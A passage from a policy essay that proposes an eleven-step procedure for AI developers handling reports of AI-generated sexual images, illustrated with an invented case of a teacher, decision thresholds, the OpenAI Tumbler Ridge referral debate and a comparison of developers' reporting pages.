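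The strongest objection to applying *Summers* to AI developers is that it could be unfair. Both hunters in *Summers* had fired carelessly, but a stranger can name any developer in a misuse report. A company that has good safeguards and had nothing to do with the reported picture is more like a hunter who never fired. A court should therefore require evidence that the company was careless, and some evidence pointing to its model, before making it pay when nobody can prove whose model produced the picture.

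A court needs much less evidence to order a developer to preserve its records, search them and disclose the result than to hold it liable. Such an order takes a few hours of staff time from a developer that wasn't involved, and it may give the victim the only evidence that could show whom to sue.

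## One report worked through from arrival to closure

Few victims have a court order that makes a developer preserve and search its records, so what happens to their evidence usually depends on the developer's own procedure. The eleven steps below are a proposal, put together from practices in software security, platform law, drug safety and the courts. An invented report shows how they would work:

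> I teach at a secondary school. A sexual picture of me is going round on pupils' phones. I never posed for it. Someone made it with your image generator, and I think it was a boy in one of my classes. All I have is a screenshot that a colleague forwarded. I'm not giving my name, because I don't want this to follow me.

The message arrives from an anonymous address on Monday 9 March. It names the boy but gives no prompt or account, and two messaging apps compressed the screenshot before it reached her.

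| Step | Deadline | Practice it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge the report | Same day | curl's confirmation that a human has seen a report, and the FTC's case numbers |
| 2. Point to urgent help | Same day | The FTC's advice to victims about StopNCII.org |
| 3. Preserve logs | 24 hours | The duty to keep evidence once a lawsuit is likely |
| 4. Ask only for what is needed | 24 hours | The four elements of a drug-safety report |
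| 5. Check | Ten working days | The time US product-safety rules allow for an investigation |
| 6. Record a finding for each claim | Ten working days | The CVE catalogue's separate tag for disputed entries |
| 7. Choose interim measures | From the first day | Microsoft's filter change after the Taylor Swift images |
| 8. Tell others | Once the reporter agrees, if it would identify her | The device makers' duty to forward misdirected reports |
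| 9. Reply with reasons | Ten working days | curl's explanations of rejected reports |
| 10. Allow a challenge | Six months | The DSA's complaint system |
| 11. Reopen on new evidence | Any time | The EU AI Act's incomplete first reports, which a provider can add to later |

### The first day

The acknowledgement needs a case number, or the teacher may not know which message a later answer concerns. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland and sent OpenAI 20 reports about harmful answers from ChatGPT. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, with no indication of which report it answered. The test used a single account to report answers that account had received, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat the teacher. OpenAI now tells reporters on its *Report Content* form to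 expect confirmation that their report has arrived.

The same message points the teacher to help that doesn't depend on which model made the picture. If someone has posted it on a social network, she should write to that network first. Through its *US Take It Down Act* page, X lets people in the United States report without an account and promises to remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid report. The Act requires a signature and contact details, so she can't stay anonymous, but someone she authorises can sign for her. In Britain, SWGfL's *Responding to AI misuse and “Undressing” Images on Social Media* directs people in her position to support. The developer doesn't know where she lives, so it should list services in several countries.

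A trained reviewer then opens the screenshot on a restricted system, because the sender could be lying about who is in it. If the person looks like a child, the reviewer stops and follows the rules for reporting child sexual abuse material.

Preserving logs is difficult when nobody knows which account or prompt produced the picture. Keeping every picture the generator made that month would retain the files of thousands of strangers because of one complaint. On the first day, the developer can instead compare the screenshot with the image fingerprints it has stored and copy the records behind the 50 nearest matches. Most of these will have nothing to do with the teacher, so staff should not open the copies unless later evidence points to one of them.

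The developer asks her four questions:

- Does anyone still have the file as it first arrived?
- When did the picture first appear?
- Does she recognise the photo that someone altered?
- May the developer share the picture's fingerprint with other companies?

The question about the photo could help most. If the photo was her portrait on the school's website, the developer could search its users' uploads for that portrait, and the poor quality of the screenshot would matter much less. The developer does not ask for her legal name, her employer or proof that the boy did it, because it can search without them.

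### What the checks find

The teacher first saw the picture on 5 March. She does not recognise the original photo, and her colleague has deleted the message. She agrees to let the developer share the fingerprint.

None of the 50 results is close enough to count as a match, the developer finds no watermark, and its detector does not flag the screenshot. If the developer initially put the chance that its model made the picture at 30%, the detector result lowers it to 21%, as it did for the recompressed copy in the earlier example. The lack of a watermark or fingerprint match should lower it only slightly further, because the compression that weakened the detector could also have erased a watermark or prevented a match.

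The developer also has the boy's name, but it should not use it to find his account and read his conversations based only on an anonymous report. The fingerprint search already covers his account, if he has one, without showing staff what he has written.

The case file then records a finding for each claim. A sexual picture of a woman exists, but the developer could not determine whether AI made it, whether its own model did, or whether the boy was responsible. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes only two results of reviewing a notice. Either OpenAI finds a violation, sometimes in a different category from the one reported, or it finds none and closes the report without further action. A procedure with only those results would probably record the teacher's case as "no violation found", even though the developer could not tell whether there was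 one.

### How sure the developer must be before it acts

The rule for hiding a picture before checking a complaint also works for other measures. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, H the harm that acting avoids if it is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false. Acting is better than waiting when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

Only the ratio of C to H matters, so we can set H at 100 and judge the other values against it. The values below are assumptions, and the last three columns show how the threshold moves if they are wrong.

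| Measure | What p refers to | C | Threshold | C halved | C doubled | Measure avoids only a fifth of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | The model | 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Block her likeness | The model | 10 | 9% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| Suspend an account | The account | 30 | 23% | 13% | 38% | 60% |
| Name a person to the police | The person | 200 | 67% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

At 21%, the developer should preserve the logs and block the teacher's likeness. Blocking means comparing faces in uploaded photos with hers and refusing to edit any that match. The developer will sometimes refuse to edit a photo of somebody who looks like her, which is one reason blocking has more drawbacks than preserving logs. The developer must also confirm that the sender is the woman in the picture before storing a record of her face. A selfie check can confirm this without her legal name, and the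 teacher agrees to one.

The 21% is the chance that this developer's model produced the picture, regardless of who made it, so it should not be compared with the 23% needed to suspend the boy's account. If there is a 50% chance that the boy made the picture with any tool, the chance that he made it with this model is only about 10%, which is too low to suspend his account. Even the 50% is too low for the developer to name him to the police.

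The decision to preserve logs holds under all the assumed costs in the table, because its threshold never exceeds 5%. The case for blocking is less secure, because if whoever made the picture has already moved to another tool, the block might avoid only a fifth of the harm, and 21% would no longer be enough to justify it. Suspending an account is similarly limited, since it can prevent new pictures but can't remove the copies on pupils' phones.

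The threshold for naming someone to the police ranges from 50% to 91%, depending on the assumed harm from a wrong decision either way. If a plausible change in those assumptions would reverse the decision, a second reviewer should decide, and the file should show which assumptions they used. Written estimates would let the developer compare similar cases and notice if it was treating famous complainants better than teachers.

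### Telling other companies and the police

The developer sends the picture's fingerprint to other image companies, because one of their models may have made it. Only the teacher's word links the picture to the developer's own model, so the developer does not presume that its model made it, whereas a drug company might presume that a reported drug was its own. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the teacher would otherwise probably have to write to each company herself. The developer does not contact the school, since that could expose her and the boy.

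Deciding whether to tell the police is harder, and OpenAI's experience shows that staying silent can also be a mistake. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, OpenAI had decided that the account did not meet its test for reporting, an "imminent and credible risk" that the user would seriously hurt someone else.

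In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had not referred the account because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

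It is unclear whether this change came before or after the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked for the exact date. Other promises in the letter clearly came afterwards:

- direct contacts with Canadian police
- periodic reviews of the thresholds at which software flags an account
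- better detection of banned users who return.

The last promise responded to OpenAI's failure to discover the shooter's second account until after the shooter's name became public.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still uses "imminent and credible risk" as the test for telling the police, so the change is in what evidence can meet that test. Software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". OpenAI does not list those criteria in that document.

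OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so the figure cannot show whether referrals have risen. The figure also does not show how many referrals were justified. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI's first report on its violence prevention is due in early 2027.

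British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that it should have warned the police. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press (2026). Without the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers' decision in June 2025 was reasonable.

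The formula gives a much lower threshold when lives are at stake. If H were 20,000 and C stayed at 200, a developer should tell the police once the probability reaches about 1%. But if it referred 10,000 accounts that each carried a 1% risk, about 9,900 would belong to people who were never going to attack anyone. The police could not follow up so many referrals properly, so each would prevent less harm, and the threshold should rise. Geist argues for more transparency about these decisions rather than more reports to the police.

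At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI knew which model and account were involved but not what the user would do. In the teacher's case, the harm has already happened and it is unclear who caused it, so a test of imminent risk gives little guidance. The developer should tell the teacher how to go to the police herself and offer to preserve records for the police.

### The reply, and a better copy

On 20 March the developer sends its findings:

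> We can't tell whether our model made the picture you reported in case 4471. We compared your screenshot with pictures from our own website and app between 9 February and 9 March and found no clear match. We can't search pictures that people made through other companies' apps. Our detector didn't flag the screenshot, but it misses most copies this compressed. We've blocked our generator from editing photos of your face. We will keep the records we copied until 20 September. If you find an earlier copy of the picture, we'll look again. If you think we've made a mistake, you can ask a different member of staff to review the case before that date.

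The reply gives her something specific to challenge. She might point out that pupils were sharing the picture in January, before the search period began. A channel for challenges will also attract messages that belong elsewhere. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers Tumblr in late 2025, counts 153 appeals, of which 144 did not challenge a decision on an earlier report. One of the other nine succeeded. Sorting the messages takes time, but nine real appeals are not many to review.

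Someone who challenges a decision is asking the developer to reconsider the evidence it already had, whereas reopening a case requires new evidence. For example, when Google refuses a request to remove fake sexual images from search results, it briefly explains why and lets the person apply again with more material.

On 20 April a parent gives the teacher a copy of the picture straight from the first group chat, and she forwards it to the developer. It clearly matches one of the 50 records the developer saved on the first day, a picture the generator made on the evening of 3 March. The developer normally deletes such records after 30 days, so it would have found no match if it had not saved them early.

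| Claim | Finding on 20 March | Finding after the new copy |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter is the woman in the picture | Confirmed by the selfie check | Confirmed |
| AI made the picture | Undetermined | Confirmed |
| This developer's model made it | Undetermined, about 21% | Confirmed |
| A particular account requested it | Undetermined | Confirmed |
| The boy requested it | Undetermined | Undetermined |

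The account belongs to the boy's mother, and its history suggests that at least two teenagers use it. The developer suspends it because the probability that someone used it to make the request is now far above even the 60% threshold. It tells the mother which rule someone broke and how to appeal, but not who complained. The reviewers put the probability that the boy made the request at 60%, which is below the 67% threshold for naming him to the police, so they do not name him. If they had rated the harm of a false accusation at 100 instead of 200, the threshold would have been 50% and they would have named him. A second reviewer agrees with the higher rating because the boy is a child and his brother may have made the request.

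The police can still ask for the records. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 government content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. Its *Trust & transparency* page shows 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The developer tells the teacher that its model made the picture and that it is keeping the records in case the police request them. It then deletes the other 49 copies and closes the case.

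A developer may also need to reopen cases when its rules change. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI would review previously flagged accounts under its new criteria. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. Reviewing every old case would be a lot of work, but a developer could start with those that reviewers escalated but narrowly decided not to refer.

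### What developers publish about their own procedures

OpenAI describes in fair detail how it handles conversations that its software flags, but it publishes less about reports from outsiders. On its *Transparency & content moderation* page, OpenAI says it aims to review these reports "as quickly as possible" and will tell reporters about any enforcement "as appropriate". Users can appeal a penalty, and OpenAI may act against people who send manifestly unfounded notices.

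Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks people who report safety issues for enough detail to replicate them, which the teacher could not provide. It also has a form for reporting harmful content. Anthropic warns people who repeatedly submit unfounded notices before it stops processing their notices.

xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets the firmest deadline. It promises to remove pictures from Grok within 48 hours of a valid request and to notify the reporter of the outcome. It does not promise to find out who made a copy circulating elsewhere.

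Google has a form for people to report that someone used its Gemini app to put their likeness into a picture or video. The complainant must be an adult, sign in with a personal account, give a full legal name and pass a selfie check. If Google's software determines that the company's AI did not make the file, the complainant cannot submit the form.

| Developer | What it promises a reporter | Deadline | What would hinder the teacher |
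|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Confirmation of receipt, and news of enforcement "as appropriate" | None fixed | The form did not allow anonymity in the 2025 survey |
| Anthropic | A warning before it suspends someone's notices | None stated | She has no prompt or shared conversation to report |
| Google | Confirmation of receipt, but no later updates | None stated | Her anonymity, and the automated check on her screenshot |
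| xAI | Removal and notice of the outcome | 48 hours | She has no link to the picture on Grok |

None of these four reporting pages commits the company to preserving logs when a report arrives, explains what happens when a check is inconclusive, or states what evidence each kind of measure requires. The companies may have internal rules on all three, but a reporter who cannot see those rules cannot tell whether staff followed them. Sidhu and colleagues add that without a standard way to classify AI incidents, it may be hard to compare how companies triage them.

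### Verify first, or believe every report?

Google's form comes close to a position that many developers might find attractive:

1. A developer owes a victim something only if its model harmed her.
2. Until it has verified this, it does not know that its model did.
3. Acting on an unverified report may harm an innocent user.
4. The developer therefore owes her nothing until it has verified its model's role.

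The developer should keep evidence whatever the model's role, though it is reasonable to make compensation depend on that role. Until it has checked, the developer is in the position of a shop whose camera may have filmed a robbery next door. The shop has done nothing wrong, but it should keep the recording when the victim asks.

The developer doesn't know whether the report is true, but not looking can keep it from finding out. Suspending accounts or naming people can harm innocent users, but copying 50 records without opening them puts those users at very little risk. If the developer has no duty to keep logs until it has verified a report, it may also lose the logs it needs to verify that report. In the teacher's case, those logs would have been gone by April.

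Google's form is mainly a way to seek action against a user, and Google sends people who want a picture removed to other forms. Requiring evidence about the model makes sense before restricting an account. But the software checks that evidence before the form can be submitted, so if it wrongly rejects a compressed screenshot, the person cannot put her complaint on file.

Some advocates for victims might argue the reverse:

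1. People who report sexual fakes of themselves are almost always telling the truth.
2. Doubting them adds to the harm and discourages others from reporting.
3. Ignoring a true report does more harm than acting on a false one.
4. A developer should therefore treat every report as true.

The teacher's honesty is good evidence that she never posed for the picture, but much weaker evidence of which model made it or whether the boy was responsible.

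The worry about discouraging victims is a good reason to answer quickly and not demand proof they can't have, but it doesn't require the developer to accept an accusation against someone else. Comparing the harms supports blocking her likeness, because the harm of a wrongful refusal is 100 and the harm of a mistaken block is 10. It does not support naming the boy, where the assumed harm of a mistake is 200.

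Believing every report would also encourage false ones. At present, a liar gains little from sending an anonymous message to an AI company. If each message led to a suspension, anyone could use one against a rival or a former partner, and a smaller share of reports would be honest. The rule can even contradict itself. If the teacher's colleague had also written to a second company and blamed its model for the same picture, each company would have had to accept that its own model made it.
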